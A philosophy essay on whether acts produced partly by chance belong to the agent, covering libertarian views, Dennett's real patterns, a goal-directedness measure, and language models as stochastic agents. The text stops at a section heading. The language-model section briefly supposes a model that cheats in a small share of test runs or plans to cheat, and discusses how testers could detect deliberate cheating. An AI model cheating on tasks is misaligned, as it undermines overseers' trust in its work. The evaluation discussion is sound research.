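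Following Robert Nozick, McCall and Lowe hold that reasons do not come with fixed weights and that Jane has to decide how much each one matters. Nozick thought that the decision itself establishes the weights, but then the weights could not help explain the decision. McCall and Lowe therefore say that Jane assigns them as she deliberates, like a judge working out an opinion. She might give the beach house more weight on one occasion than on another, even from the same starting point. If her deliberation were replayed a thousand times, she might choose Hawaii 452 times and Colorado 548 times, each time based on reasons.

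McCall and Lowe contrast Jane's deliberation with a chance event such as a coin toss. When a coin lands, the probability of heads jumps from one half to 1 or 0. While Jane deliberates, the probability of each option rises and falls continuously until one option's probability reaches 1.

The continuous change in probability can't make the decision Jane's, because the probability that a randomly drifting particle will leave by the left of two exits also changes continuously, and the particle isn't deliberating. Jane's reasons and judgment must make the difference. But Jones has reasons and judgment too, so if they protect Jane from the replay argument, they should also protect Jones. McCall and Lowe attribute the differences between replays to the free exercise of Jane's judgment rather than to random events. A critic will ask how free judgment differs from a random event here, since nothing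 about Jane before the replays explains why her judgment went differently.

A long deliberation does let Jane respond to what chance brings up, as she did when she checked her enthusiasm for the canyon against the cost. If a random event settled the matter at the last moment, she would have no opportunity to correct it.

### What an action settles

Helen Steward holds that agency itself requires indeterminism. On her view, an agent settles certain matters by acting, and those matters remain open until then. Her view faces what Michael Garnett calls the rational cost problem. If an agent's practical reasoning always contains some chance, the agent is always at risk of acting irrationally, and we would surely be better off without that kind of freedom.

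Steward (2013), in *Responses*, replies with the example of Joe, who lives in a miserable bedsit and has every reason to move in with his girlfriend. She agrees that Joe's reasons should determine what he decides. But his decision is an event that happens at a particular time, and he usually has no reason to make it at exactly that moment. The timing of his decision can therefore be undetermined even if his reasons determine what he decides.

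Garnett's "Crazy Singer" case removes this freedom over timing. Singer will kill your family unless you press a button at exactly the moment he specifies. You have a decisive reason to press it at that moment, and any chance that you won't, perhaps because you freeze with terror, is a chance that your family dies. It is hard to believe that your freedom depends on there being such a chance.

In her earlier work, Steward thought she could accept that you had no relevant possibility of not pressing the button, because your action would still settle other things, such as exactly how your finger moved. She later saw that Singer could also specify the movement, down to the smallest detail. No human could comply perfectly, so the action would still settle something. But as Steward recognises, it would be odd if agency depended on our inability to control our movements more precisely.

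Steward's new answer is that pressing the button takes care. Even someone with perfect control over their body might have to concentrate, or try not to think about what was at stake. She contrasts this with being attached to a machine that moves your finger correctly at the right moment. You might be glad of the machine, but the movement would no longer be your action. Without the machine, you could fail, and you prevent failure by paying attention. She concludes that this possibility of failure may be the one that matters.

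This answer explains why an agent might need to be able to fail, and it does so without treating failure as valuable. But it doesn't show that the future must be open. Even if it was determined that you would concentrate and succeed, you would have succeeded because you concentrated, and the machine would still have made your concentration unnecessary. Steward's comparison supports the claim that acting requires control better than it supports the claim that control requires indeterminism. Someone who wants to attribute chance acts to agents needs only the first claim, provided that chance does not remove the control.

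### Controlling a noisy process

Potter and Mitchell argue that chance does not remove an agent's control. In their view, the physical state of a brain and the laws of physics leave a range of futures open, and the organisation of the whole system narrows that range. They compare this with a computer, whose hardware design and running software constrain how electrons flow without breaking any physical law. They reject the view that the brain is deterministic except for occasional random events that push it off course.

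Living things had to control their behaviour despite constant molecular noise, and those that did it better were more likely to survive. Potter and Mitchell conclude that control requires an agent only to make a result likely, at the level of detail that matters to it, not to guarantee it. They therefore reply to arguments like Moore's about calcium channels that an agent does not have to control each microscopic event in its brain, because no single one is the source of its act.

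Potter and Mitchell describe a decision as the whole system settling into a stable state. As Jane comes to favour Hawaii, her brain approaches a state of commitment to Hawaii, and it cannot suddenly jump to a commitment to Colorado. She can change her mind, but that takes time and further thought. They therefore reject the common libertarian requirement that an agent be able to decide otherwise right up to the moment of decision. That ability would only allow Jane to act against her own judgment.

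Potter and Mitchell also claim that Jane's deliberation explains why she chose Hawaii rather than Colorado, because by the end she gave more weight to the reasons for Hawaii. This is a contrastive explanation of her choice, but the critic can now ask why she weighted the reasons that way. They answer that she worked out the weights in a noisy process and that nothing about her beforehand fixed the result. That leaves the same gap at an earlier stage, because it doesn't explain why she came to give more weight to the reasons for Hawaii than to those for Colorado.

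In *Undetermined*, Mitchell (2025) argues that we could not have weights fixed in advance for every situation, just as a country could not replace its judges with a formula that calculates sentences from its laws and precedents. Potter and Mitchell use the same point against van Inwagen. They think his replay argument requires a brain that has already encoded the probability of every possible response to every situation, which would be far too much to store.

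But the replay argument concerns only one situation, and a system can have a probability of doing something without storing that probability anywhere. The 6/7 probability that Müller and Briegel's cat will jump follows from the strengths of the connections in its memory, although the number itself isn't stored there. Jane's probability of choosing Hawaii could likewise follow from the state of her brain, even though she has to deliberate to reach a decision.

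Goff, replying to an earlier paper by Mitchell, thinks that if physics fixes the probabilities of an agent's choices, those probabilities constrain the agent as much as deterministic laws would. Suppose physics gives Goff a 90 per cent chance of watering his dragon tree, and someone makes a million exact duplicates of him at the moment of choice. If they act independently, the number who water the tree will almost always be within 1,000 of 900,000. Goff argues that we could not expect this regularity if the choice were totally up to each duplicate. He suggests that the laws of physics may describe only what happens when nothing else interferes, so an agent's own causal powers could alter the probabilities.

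Goff assumes for the sake of argument that a free choice must be up to the agent in a way that determinism would rule out. His objection is strong against that kind of freedom, but weaker against attributing the act to the agent. The 90 per cent rate could come from the duplicates' shared affection for the tree, in which case we would expect most to water it and some to neglect it. A probability of 0.9 lets us predict about how many will water the tree, but unlike a deterministic law, it leaves both acts possible for each duplicate.

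Tom Clark, in *The Disutility of Indeterminism*, replies to Potter and Mitchell that chance contributes nothing to control, since the agents they describe have to constrain indeterminism before they can control anything. He also asks why anyone would want to be able to act otherwise than their character, desires and deliberation determine. He argues that this ability would separate them from their choice, because a choice is theirs only if we can trace it to those things. Clark accepts that agents have robust causal powers but thinks they would have them just as much under determinism.

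Clark is right that Potter and Mitchell mostly describe agents limiting chance, which does not show that chance gives agents more control. But his claim that to control a choice is to necessitate it is too strong. Someone steering a boat through choppy water can keep it on course without determining its exact position at every moment.

Unlike the boat, which has a course to keep to, Jane has not yet decided where to go. Her wish for a good holiday rules out many options, but both Hawaii and Colorado would satisfy it. Constraining noise better explains how an agent achieves an aim it already has than how it adopts one of two aims. Potter and Mitchell would say that Jane forms the more specific aim as she deliberates. If chance affects how she forms it, her control ensures that she ends up with a holiday she has good reason to want, but not that it will be Hawaii.

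### Physical chance and computed chance

After defending his two-stage model, Dennett points out that it may not need indeterminism. A deterministic random number generator could supply Jones's considerations, or her breakfast might determine them, and the model would work just as well. Even a complete map of her neurons at work would not let us clearly test whether the process was deterministic.

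Briegel and Müller likewise hold that an agent's behaviour would look much the same if pseudo-random numbers replaced physical chance, but their argument that agency is compatible with indeterminism still depends on physical chance. The difference could also matter in a contest, because an opponent who knew the generator and its starting value could predict the agent's every move. However, an animal escaping from a predator only needs to be unpredictable to that predator.

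It's harder to see why the difference between physical chance and a deterministic random number generator should affect whose act it is. Two agents could have the same memories, past rewards and tendencies, and differ only in which of these they use. Neither would control the next number, so an argument from lack of control, like Moore's, applies equally to the deterministic agent.

The second agent also illustrates what Christian List argues in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, that whether a system is deterministic depends on the level at which we describe it. Several futures are possible for the agent if we describe only its memories and the connections between them, but only one is possible if we include the generator's internal state. In List's simplified model, each detailed physical state leads to exactly one later state. Higher-level histories can still branch, because several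 physical states can count as the same higher-level state and lead to different higher-level results.

Psychological states may be like this. Different arrangements of neurons could all amount to wanting chocolate and believing there is some in the kitchen. A person in that state might go to the kitchen or stay put, depending on physical details that make no difference to what they want or believe. List concludes that more than one option can be open to an agent even if physics is deterministic.

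Critics object that the future only seems open because we do not know the physical details. List answers that whether there is indeterminism at the psychological level depends on what psychological states determine, not on facts about physical states. He thinks the human and social sciences cannot explain behaviour without assuming that people have options, so we should accept that people really have them. There may be no most basic level at which to settle the question. List and Marcus Pivato have shown that an endless series of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, is at least coherent.

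List also denies that having several options is the same as acting at random. Our theories of human action distinguish what a person could choose from what they do choose, often for intelligible reasons. This answer works well when the person's reasons favour one option, but less well for an evenly balanced choice like Ruth's. A coin toss is also open when we describe only what we can see of the coin, so an open future at a higher level is not enough for agency. List accepts this, since he also requires intentional agency and causation by mental states.

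If List is right, an agent's psychology can leave its acts open whatever physicists discover. This is not indeterminism about the world as a whole, because the present state of the world also includes the physical details. But even if determinism is true, compatibilists would have to explain how acts left open in this way can belong to the agent.

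## Finding the intention in the pattern of behaviour

Someone who sees a cat jump onto a desk once can't tell whether it wanted the warmth, its owner's attention or nothing in particular, but if it jumps up only on sunny days, it probably wants the warmth. The pattern is evidence of the desire, but some philosophers think it is also more than that. They think that having a desire or an intention largely consists in behaving, over many occasions, as something with that desire or intention would. If so, chance in a single act gives us less reason to deny that the agent has an intention, because a pattern can hold despite many exceptions.

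### The intentional stance

The best-known version of this view is Dennett's. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will do its job, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and desires and expect it to do what makes sense given them. Dennett discussed these stances as early as *Intentional Systems* (1971).

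In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett points out that the intentional stance saves a lot of work in predicting behaviour. Anyone can predict that a person will duck if you throw a brick at them, but nobody could do it by tracing photons from the brick to the eye and signals from there to the muscles. Dennett thinks this predictive success entitles us to say that people, and perhaps some animals and machines, have beliefs and desires.

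The prediction doesn't have to single out one act. Dennett says that in chess the intentional stance can usually rule out only ninety per cent of an opponent's legal moves. If she has thirty, that leaves three. Her wish to win explains why she played one of the three rather than throwing away her queen, but not why she chose that one over the other two. She is in the same position as Ruth, who likes vanilla and chocolate equally and can't stand pistachio.

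### How a pattern survives noise

Dennett answers the suspicion that such patterns exist only in the observer's mind with a set of printed frames, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. Every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which produces five black bars. A computer program then changes some of the dots at random, more in some frames than in others. The bars are still easy to see in most of the frames but have disappeared in the noisiest one, although the same program produced it.

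Dennett's test for a real pattern is whether it allows a shorter description. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. If we can send it exactly in fewer bits, for example as "five bars, except for dots 57, 88 and so on", the bars are really there, whether or not anyone has noticed them. When a share *q* of the dots departs from the bars, the most efficient code saves

1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

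bits per dot, ignoring the few bits needed to describe the bars themselves. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, this comes to about 170 bits for the whole frame. If half are wrong, it comes to nothing. A pattern can therefore be real although a quarter of its elements don't fit it.

The program made these frames by adding noise to perfect bars. Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs were similar. In his view, the brain contains sentences in a language of thought, and slips and accidents partly obscure their effects on behaviour. Dennett made a second set of frames to show another possibility. He started with black dots scattered more densely around five positions, with no edges between black and white. The program then repeatedly placed a narrow window at random on the frame and gave all the dots inside it the majority colour. Rough bars with visible edges gradually appeared, although the process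 never used clean ones.

This second possibility matters for agents like Müller and Briegel's cat, whose every step through memory is random. The cat's liking for the sunny desk may be as real a pattern as that of a creature that has the desire stored in its head and occasionally makes a mistake in acting on it, even though the cat has no perfect plan for chance to disturb.

### Inferring a goal from choices

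A simple formula makes the idea exact. Suppose an agent chooses among several actions, and *Q*(*a*) is the value to it of action *a*. In a softmax policy, also called a Boltzmann policy, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(*βQ*):

*P*(*a*) = exp(*βQ*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*βQ*(*b*))

The sum runs over all the available actions *b*. The number *β* measures how consistently the agent chooses the actions it values most. If *β* is 0, all actions are equally likely. As *β* grows, the agent comes closer to always taking the best one.

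Suppose Ruth has come to prefer vanilla, so vanilla has a value of 1 and chocolate a value of 0, and *β* is 2. She takes vanilla with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. A friend who doesn't know this wonders whether she has a preference or tosses a fair coin. On the first visit she takes vanilla. The probability of this is 0.88 if she has the preference and 0.5 if she tosses a coin, so it favours the preference by only 1.76 to 1. Taking chocolate would have favoured the coin by about 4.2 to 1.

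After a hundred visits, she has taken vanilla 88 times. The friend multiplies the ratios for all the visits, or adds their natural logarithms. Each vanilla adds 0.566 to the sum and each chocolate subtracts 1.434. The total is about 33, which is a ratio of more than 100 trillion to 1 in favour of the preference.

Each of Ruth's twelve choices of chocolate counted against the preference at the time, but we should expect about twelve from a preference of this strength. If the friend had assumed that Ruth always takes what she likes best, the first chocolate would have refuted the assumption. The friend can find the preference only by allowing for noise in her choices.

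Values of 2 and 0 with a *β* of 1 produce exactly the same behaviour, so the friend still can't tell from the record whether Ruth has a strong preference that she follows unreliably or a weaker one that she follows more reliably. More seriously, a coin biased 88 to 12 towards vanilla fits the record just as well as a preference does. To rule out the coin, the friend has to see what happens when circumstances change. If Ruth learns that the vanilla has gone off, she should switch to chocolate, while the coin would still favour vanilla.

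If she likes the two flavours equally, as she did originally, the formula gives each a probability of one half, whatever the value of *β*. Her choices between them will look like coin tosses. We can see her aim only when the options include a flavour she dislikes. If vanilla and chocolate both have a value of 1 and pistachio has a value of −1, a *β* of 2 means she takes pistachio on fewer than one visit in a hundred. This pattern supports the claim that she aims to get a flavour she likes, but not the claim that she aims to get vanilla in particular.

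### A measure of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's idea with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. Its first example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse perceives where the cheese is and goes left or right.

To calculate the measure, we first choose a goal to test, such as getting the cheese. For every average level of success that the mouse could achieve, we find the most random policy that achieves it. Such a policy assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and how well it pursues it. In a single decision like this one, these policies are softmax policies with different values of *β*. We then take the one that best predicts what the mouse does and compare it with pure guessing. For one decision among *n* options, the measure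 is

max over *β* of E[log *P*(*a*)] − log(1/*n*)

where E is the average over what the mouse actually does.

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. Ruth's preference for vanilla scores 0.33, which is the 33 units of evidence from her hundred visits divided by a hundred. The measure is therefore the average evidence per choice that the agent is pursuing the goal rather than acting at random. It is also Dennett's test in different units. A frame with a fifth of its dots wrong saves 0.28 bits per dot, which is 0.19 in natural-log units, the same as the first mouse's score.

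Suppose a mouse always goes left, wherever the cheese is. We could predict its every move, but it scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese, because knowing where the cheese is doesn't help us predict where the mouse goes. The noisy mouse scores higher than this perfectly regular one, so the measure doesn't detect regularity. Randomness lowers an agent's score only where it makes the agent less likely to reach the goal.

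MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score doesn't change if we multiply all the values by the same number, and that nothing can score above 0 for a goal it has no causal influence on, however well its behaviour matches that goal. More strangely, a mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same 0.69 as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither result looks like an accident, but they suggest adding a minus sign if we want to tell pursuit from avoidance.

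The first test of the measure used a small grid, four squares by ten, in which a simulated agent had to reach a corner without going over a cliff. Wind pushed it one square too far towards the cliff 30 per cent of the time. As the agent was made to choose at random on a growing share of its moves, from a tenth to nine-tenths, its score fell towards 0. In a second experiment the agent always acted in the best way, but the target was enlarged from one square to four. Its score for reaching the target fell, since succeeding at something easy is weaker evidence of trying. When the calculation searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent had been heading for the nearest squares of the target and that narrower goal was a better fit.

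This last result is relevant to how specifically we can describe an intention. The designers had given the agent a broad goal, but its behaviour was better evidence of a narrow one. An observer who saw only the behaviour would therefore have attributed a narrower goal to the agent than the designers had given it.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has limits. It depends on which outcomes we think of testing, so a low score may only mean that we tested the wrong ones. It also describes behaviour in one set of circumstances, and a goal that predicts behaviour well there may not do so elsewhere. They mention a related paper by Xu and Rivera that appeared after their own was accepted. They planned to apply the measure later to goals defined over a neural network's internal states, so that it would cover more than outward behaviour.

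### From the tendency to the act

Everything so far concerns how an agent tends to act. Someone could accept all of it and still attribute only tendencies to agents, not the particular acts that chance produces. They would ask what we can learn from the record of a hundred visits about a single one, such as visit 37, when Ruth took vanilla.

We can't tell how Ruth chooses just from the fact that she takes vanilla 88 per cent of the time. A softmax policy would produce that rate, but so would deliberately choosing vanilla on 76 per cent of her visits and letting something like a coin toss decide the rest, since half the tosses would come out as vanilla. On the coin-toss description, the coin decided about 12 of her 88 vanilla scoops, whereas on the softmax description all 88 came about in the same way. Further observation could help to decide between the two. If the difference in value between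 the flavours halved, Ruth would take vanilla only 73 per cent of the time under the softmax policy, but still 88 per cent of the time if she sometimes tossed a coin. Even if the evidence favoured the coin-toss description, though, we couldn't tell from the record which scoops the coin had decided.

Dennett goes further and argues that sometimes no deeper fact settles which of two interpretations describes a person's real beliefs. In his example, Brown and Jones (not the Jones with two job offers) have each worked out an interpretation of a woman called Ella. Both interpretations predict her behaviour very well over the long run, with some errors. They agree on most of what she believes and wants, but Brown's predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones's predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat his error as noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted that she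 would order steak and not lobster. Looking more closely at the last moments before the act would favour Brown, but Dennett doesn't think that this would refute Jones's interpretation as a whole.

Few people will believe that there was no fact about what Ella intended. Dennett's conclusion is more plausible when applied to the line between a minor habit and a slip. Either way, his argument shows that a pattern can be real and still leave open whether a particular act belonged to it.

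Still, Dennett argues that a predictive pattern of this sort reveals a causal power as well as a frequency. A sign saying "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more people there come to believe that lunch is free. The colour of the letters matters much less than their meaning. Ruth's preference likewise raised the probability that she would take vanilla on visit 37 from 0.5 to 0.88, so it is a good candidate for the plain explanation of what she did.

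But it is only a candidate. Suppose that on visit 37 a spasm carried Ruth's hand to the vanilla. That scoop would fit the pattern as well as the other 87, but it still wouldn't be something she did. To tell a spasm from an act, we need to know what happened in Ruth on that occasion.

Müller and Briegel also think agency must be more than a stance. Dennett describes the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one fixed rule, and points out that a large enough arrangement of cells could play chess. We could predict its moves from the intentional stance without calculating the state of trillions of cells. Müller and Briegel accept that we can describe even a deterministic world this way, but they suspect we would only be talking as if things in it acted. In their model, the cat's walk through its memory makes the act its own.

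The spasm example supports their interest in the process, but not their suspicion of determinism. The chess player in the grid also has an inner process, in which it compares possible moves, and we could find out whether that process or stray debris on the grid produced a given move. The intentional stance leaves out how the act came about, whether or not the world is deterministic.

### Seeing will in randomness

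People don't calculate likelihoods when they watch each other, and a random pattern can give them a false impression of free choice. In the first experiment of *Mistaking Randomness for Free Will* (Ebert and Wegner, 2011), 249 participants pressed P or Q a hundred times, following prompts on a screen. The prompts alternated between the two letters for some participants and were random for others. Both groups had the same amount of choice, but those with random prompts felt that they had chosen more freely, giving an average rating of 3.81 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.41 for those with alternating prompts.

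In the next experiment, 299 people watched videos of coloured triangles, which they imagined were aliens. Each alien performed seven rounds of nine movements: three steps forward, two left turns, two right turns and two rests. One kind repeated the same sequence in every round, while the other performed the movements in a new random order each time. Participants thought the random aliens had more free choice, with an average of 3.36 compared with 2.76 for the repetitive aliens.

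Ebert and Wegner then repeated the experiment with 103 people and told them that the aliens could travel only on flat ground, shown as a white path. The path covered exactly the places the alien would visit, so participants could see from the start everywhere it would go. They understood the restriction but still rated the random aliens as having more free choice (3.26 against 2.67).

These results give us reason to be cautious about relying on the impression that a creature is acting freely. The random aliens had no more reason for their movements than the others did. If van Inwagen's observers had watched Alice's reruns without any theory in mind, the variation might have made her look more free, not less free as he supposed.

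Participants did not, however, judge the random aliens to be significantly more intentional. Ebert and Wegner had avoided giving the aliens any visible goal. The averages were 3.26 and 3.04 in the first alien experiment and 3.30 and 2.89 in the second. But both differences go in the same direction, and the second experiment was small, so randomness may affect impressions of intention a little as well. Ebert and Wegner caution that their effects were modest, and that random behaviour probably has to make sense in its context before anyone takes it for free choice.

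None of this counts against Dennett's test, which depends on successful prediction and not on how an agent seems to us. Shuffling an alien's movements makes them harder to predict from any goal, so it would lower the alien's score for goal-directedness or leave it unchanged.

### Language models as stochastic agents

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are now the most familiar agents that act by chance. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula that describes Ruth, but with 1/*β* replaced by a "temperature" that programmers set. The program then usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities.

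The scores reflect how well each token continues the text, given the model's training, not how much good an outcome would do, so they are not values in the earlier sense. We can therefore infer little from randomness in the words about whether the model is consistent in what it does with them. For example, a model might refuse a request every time but word the refusal differently on each run.

For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs. If we may invent any goal, every deterministic policy perfectly pursues the goal of producing exactly what it produces. Dennett deals with a similar trick in his test for patterns. We could "compress" any frame by giving it a one-letter name, but a system with names for all possible frames would need names 900 bits long. We learn more by looking at results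 outside the text, such as whether a program the model wrote works or whether it deleted a file.

Since one run is weak evidence, a tester has to run a model many times and report a rate. Suppose a model is run equally often in each of 25 scenarios and cheats in 4 per cent of all runs. It could have a small chance of cheating in every scenario, or it could always cheat in one scenario and never in the others. In the second case, we would have much better grounds for saying that it cheats on purpose when a certain kind of opportunity arises.

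With a computer program, we can also replay a decision, as only God can in van Inwagen's story, and even hold the chance element fixed. Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" with probability 0.88 and "no" with probability 0.12. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and prints "yes" if the number is below 0.88. It draws 0.9, so it prints "no". We now reword the question, keep the number 0.9 and run the model again. If the new wording raises the probability of "yes" to 0.95, the program prints "yes". We then know that this particular output would have been different with the new wording, not just that the rate of "yes" answers would have been higher.

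This doesn't supply the missing reason, though. The program printed "no" rather than "yes" in reply to the original question because the number was 0.9 and not below 0.88. That is a full contrastive explanation, but the number is noise. It doesn't even favour "no" in itself. If the programmer had instead made the program print "no" for numbers below 0.12, the probabilities would have been the same, but 0.9 would have produced "yes". The number is no more a reason for the answer than the blue shirt was a reason for Natalia to choose one job candidate over the other.

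Language models also differ from a projective simulation agent in what happens after they act. When the cat's owner strokes it for jumping, the connections in its memory change. A language model's weights, the numbers set in training, usually stay the same after its release, however its actions turn out. What it writes stays in the text it continues from, so an act can influence later ones in the same conversation, and developers can add a memory that lasts longer. Without such a memory, the next conversation begins with the same tendencies as the last. A system with fixed tendencies can still pass Dennett's test, but the lack of lasting change matters a lot if, as Müller and Briegel think, an act belongs to an agent partly because the agent can learn from it.

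### Whether such systems have intentions

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, argues that language models combined with memory, planning and the means to act have what he calls functional free will. This is the free will we have to assume to make sense of what something does, not a power to alter the course of physical events. His examples are Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela says we need to assume that the latest agents have free will if we want to understand how they work and predict their behaviour.

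A fictional drone can illustrate this claim but not support it, because the author decides how it behaves. Voyager is a better test. To find out whether we need to treat it as having goals, we would have to compare predictions made by assuming it has goals with the best predictions made without that assumption.

Lawyers may have to ascribe intentions to AI before anyone knows whether it has them. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) discusses the intentional stance towards AI as a practical necessity in law, where intent bears on whether an agreement takes effect and who is to blame for a harm. But an institution's need to ascribe intentions to something is not evidence that the thing has them.

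List (2024) takes more care over this step in *Can AI systems have free will?*, which applies the three conditions of his general theory to AI systems: intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. Unlike Dennett, he doesn't need to say that being an agent is just being explicable as one. The success of such explanations can be evidence of agency, as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. But not every such explanation is good enough. We can describe a thermostat as wanting the room at 20 degrees, but a mechanical explanation is simpler and works just as well, so we shouldn't credit the thermostat with choices.

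One objection is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which produce text that statistically fits their input and have no stable beliefs behind it. For example, they may answer the same question differently when it is reworded. In reply, List follows Levinstein and Herrmann in arguing that an accurate internal map of the world can help a system to predict text, so training for prediction alone could give it something that works like beliefs. Researchers still have to find out whether it has. List cites a study in which Gurnee and Tegmark found representations of place and time inside language models that held up when they varied the prompt. The case of Ruth's spasm showed that we need evidence about the process behind behaviour as well as the behaviour itself, and this study provides some. But it concerns what the models represent and doesn't establish that they have aims.

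List's third condition creates a problem for chance acts. He says an agent controls an action if an intentional state makes the difference to whether it happens. Without that state the agent would not have acted, and with it the agent would also have acted in other similar circumstances. Ruth's preference for vanilla fails a strict reading of the second requirement, since she takes chocolate on twelve visits in a hundred. We could relax the requirement and ask only that she would probably have taken vanilla. But a model that cheats in 4 per cent of identical runs fails even the relaxed version if we look for the intention in its state at the start of the run, because that state usually leads to honest work.

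However, the intention may form later. Many models write out a plan before they act. In a few runs, a model may by chance write a plan to cheat, and it may carry out that plan almost every time it writes one. The plan would then make the difference that List requires, even though chance explains why the model formed it. To check this, testers would have to rerun the model from the point where the plan is complete, both with the plan and with it removed.

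Critics of List doubt that any of this is free will. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that his framework is ambiguous because it doesn't separate functional autonomy from something more demanding. It draws on Kane's worry about whether the agent is the ultimate origin of its acts, and on evidence that our ascriptions of free will depend on attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. The objection is weaker against attribution, which doesn't require an agent to be the ultimate origin of its character or a fit target for resentment. List himself says that free will in his sense isn't enough for moral responsibility.

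*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* denies more directly that language models have intentions. It argues that responsible agency requires commitments that a system makes and recognises as its own, and that a language model's apparent intentions come from elsewhere. In its view, a probabilistic mapping from inputs to outputs fully describes what the model does, and drawing an output at random does not make the model its author or mean that the model chose it.

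The objection is right that a random draw can't turn something into an agent, and a model that always printed the most probable token would be no less of an agent than one that sampled. But a probabilistic mapping doesn't rule out an agent either, since Müller and Briegel's cat has one, with a 6/7 chance of jumping. The serious part of the objection is the claim that reasons do not guide the model's outputs. If that is true, a model without any randomness would lack intentions as well. But if something in the model works as a reason by making one output more likely than another, drawing the output at random doesn't stop it from being a reason, just as Ruth's occasional choice of chocolate doesn't show that she never takes vanilla because she likes it.

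## When an act involving chance counts as intentional

An act can belong to an agent without being intentional, as when someone in Davidson's example spills coffee thinking it is tea. Whether an act involving chance is intentional depends largely on where the chance comes in. It can affect what the agent chooses, as when Ruth takes vanilla but might just as easily have taken chocolate. It can affect how the agent carries out a choice, as when a basketball player releases the ball a moment too early. Or it can affect the result after the agent has acted, as when someone throws a pair of dice. Most of the literature on luck and intentional action concerns execution and results, so its implications for choices like Ruth's still need to be worked out.

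### Skill and the agent's plan

Someone who badly wants to win the lottery, buys a ticket and wins has not won intentionally. One explanation is that they never intended to win. According to the entry on intention in the *Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, few philosophers would say that people who think their chance of winning is about one in a million intend to win, however much they want to. But some lucky agents fully expect to succeed, and we may still hesitate to call their success intentional.

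Alfred Mele and Paul Moser discussed such a case in 1994. Mike will win $20 if he throws anything other than a double six with two fair dice, and his chance of winning is 35 in 36. He plans to throw the dice and win the money, and he throws a seven. Mele and Moser deny that he intentionally avoided a double six, because he had no control over which sides landed face up. They call this statistically reliable luck.

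In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) considers their analysis of intentional action the most convincing so far. It has four conditions. First, the agent must perform an action. Second, a plan contained in an intention must guide it. Third, the action must come about roughly as the agent's evidence suggests it will, or it must display a reliable skill. Fourth, the way she performs the action must reliably lead to success, and this reliability must depend on her control over whether she succeeds. Mike does not meet the fourth condition.

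The condition about evidence and skill deals with cases where a plan succeeds only by coincidence. In one example, Ann hands out admission slips at a concert hall without looking at them, giving men blue slips from her left pocket and women red slips from her right. One slip in her left pocket is white litmus paper, which turns blue when Harry touches it. Harry gets a slip of the right colour, as Ann planned, but only by coincidence.

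Mele and Moser define skill as a tendency to succeed more often than one would by chance alone, given the intention and a suitable situation. A skilled agent need not succeed most of the time. A professional basketball player who makes 40 per cent of her three-point shots in games has an excellent record, and when one goes in, we would normally say that she made it intentionally. Mike's chance of success is more than twice as high. If Mele and Moser are right about him, a high probability of success is neither necessary nor sufficient for intentional action.

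### Control as repeatable success

Shepherd thinks control is just a kind of reliability. When a success looks lucky, we ask whether the person could do it again. Frankie, a hopeless batter, shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits the first home run of his life. This is exactly what he intended, but he would almost certainly have missed if the ball had come in slightly faster or his swing had been slightly different.

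For Shepherd, an agent's degree of control over a goal is the rate at which she achieves it across a well-selected set of circumstances. In each circumstance, a plan containing that goal must help to cause her behaviour, and the set must be large enough that adding more cases would hardly change the rate. If Bill aims a dart at the bullseye in 100 different circumstances and hits it 11 times, his control over hitting it is 0.11. If he gets within an inch 46 times and within five inches 82 times, he has more control over those less exact results. The rate also depends on which circumstances we include, so no single figure sums up his ability. For example, an amateur may throw well in his own pub and badly everywhere else.

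Shepherd concludes that to act intentionally is to exercise enough control in making one's behaviour fit a good plan, meaning one that usually works if followed. Like Potter and Mitchell's view of control, this account doesn't require agents to guarantee any single outcome. It therefore answers the version of Shabo's argument about the swimming pupil's elbow. If the pupil's attempts to raise the elbow succeed on nine strokes out of ten, at different speeds and levels of tiredness, the pupil has a good deal of control and raises it intentionally on those nine.

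But if control is only reliability, Mike has control too. Shepherd accepts this and compares Mike with Nash, who makes 92 per cent of his free throws. Nash can take a deep breath and concentrate, but once he has done all he can, he is in Mike's position, with fixed odds and no way to intervene. Shepherd also cites Joshua Gert's argument that someone who triggers a device with a 92 per cent chance of killing a person, and does kill them, has killed intentionally, even though the killer could do nothing to improve the odds.

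These examples show that fixed odds don't rule out intentional action. But Nash and Mike differ in how their aims affect the result, which their success rates don't measure. If Nash had wanted to miss, he would have thrown the ball differently and missed. If Mike had wanted a double six, he would have thrown the dice in the same way and almost certainly got something else, because his aim affects whether he throws but not which numbers come up. Gert's killer, by contrast, would not have triggered the device without wanting the victim dead. To measure control, then, we should ask how often an agent succeeds and also how often she would get the same result while aiming at something else.

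### When chance comes before the intention

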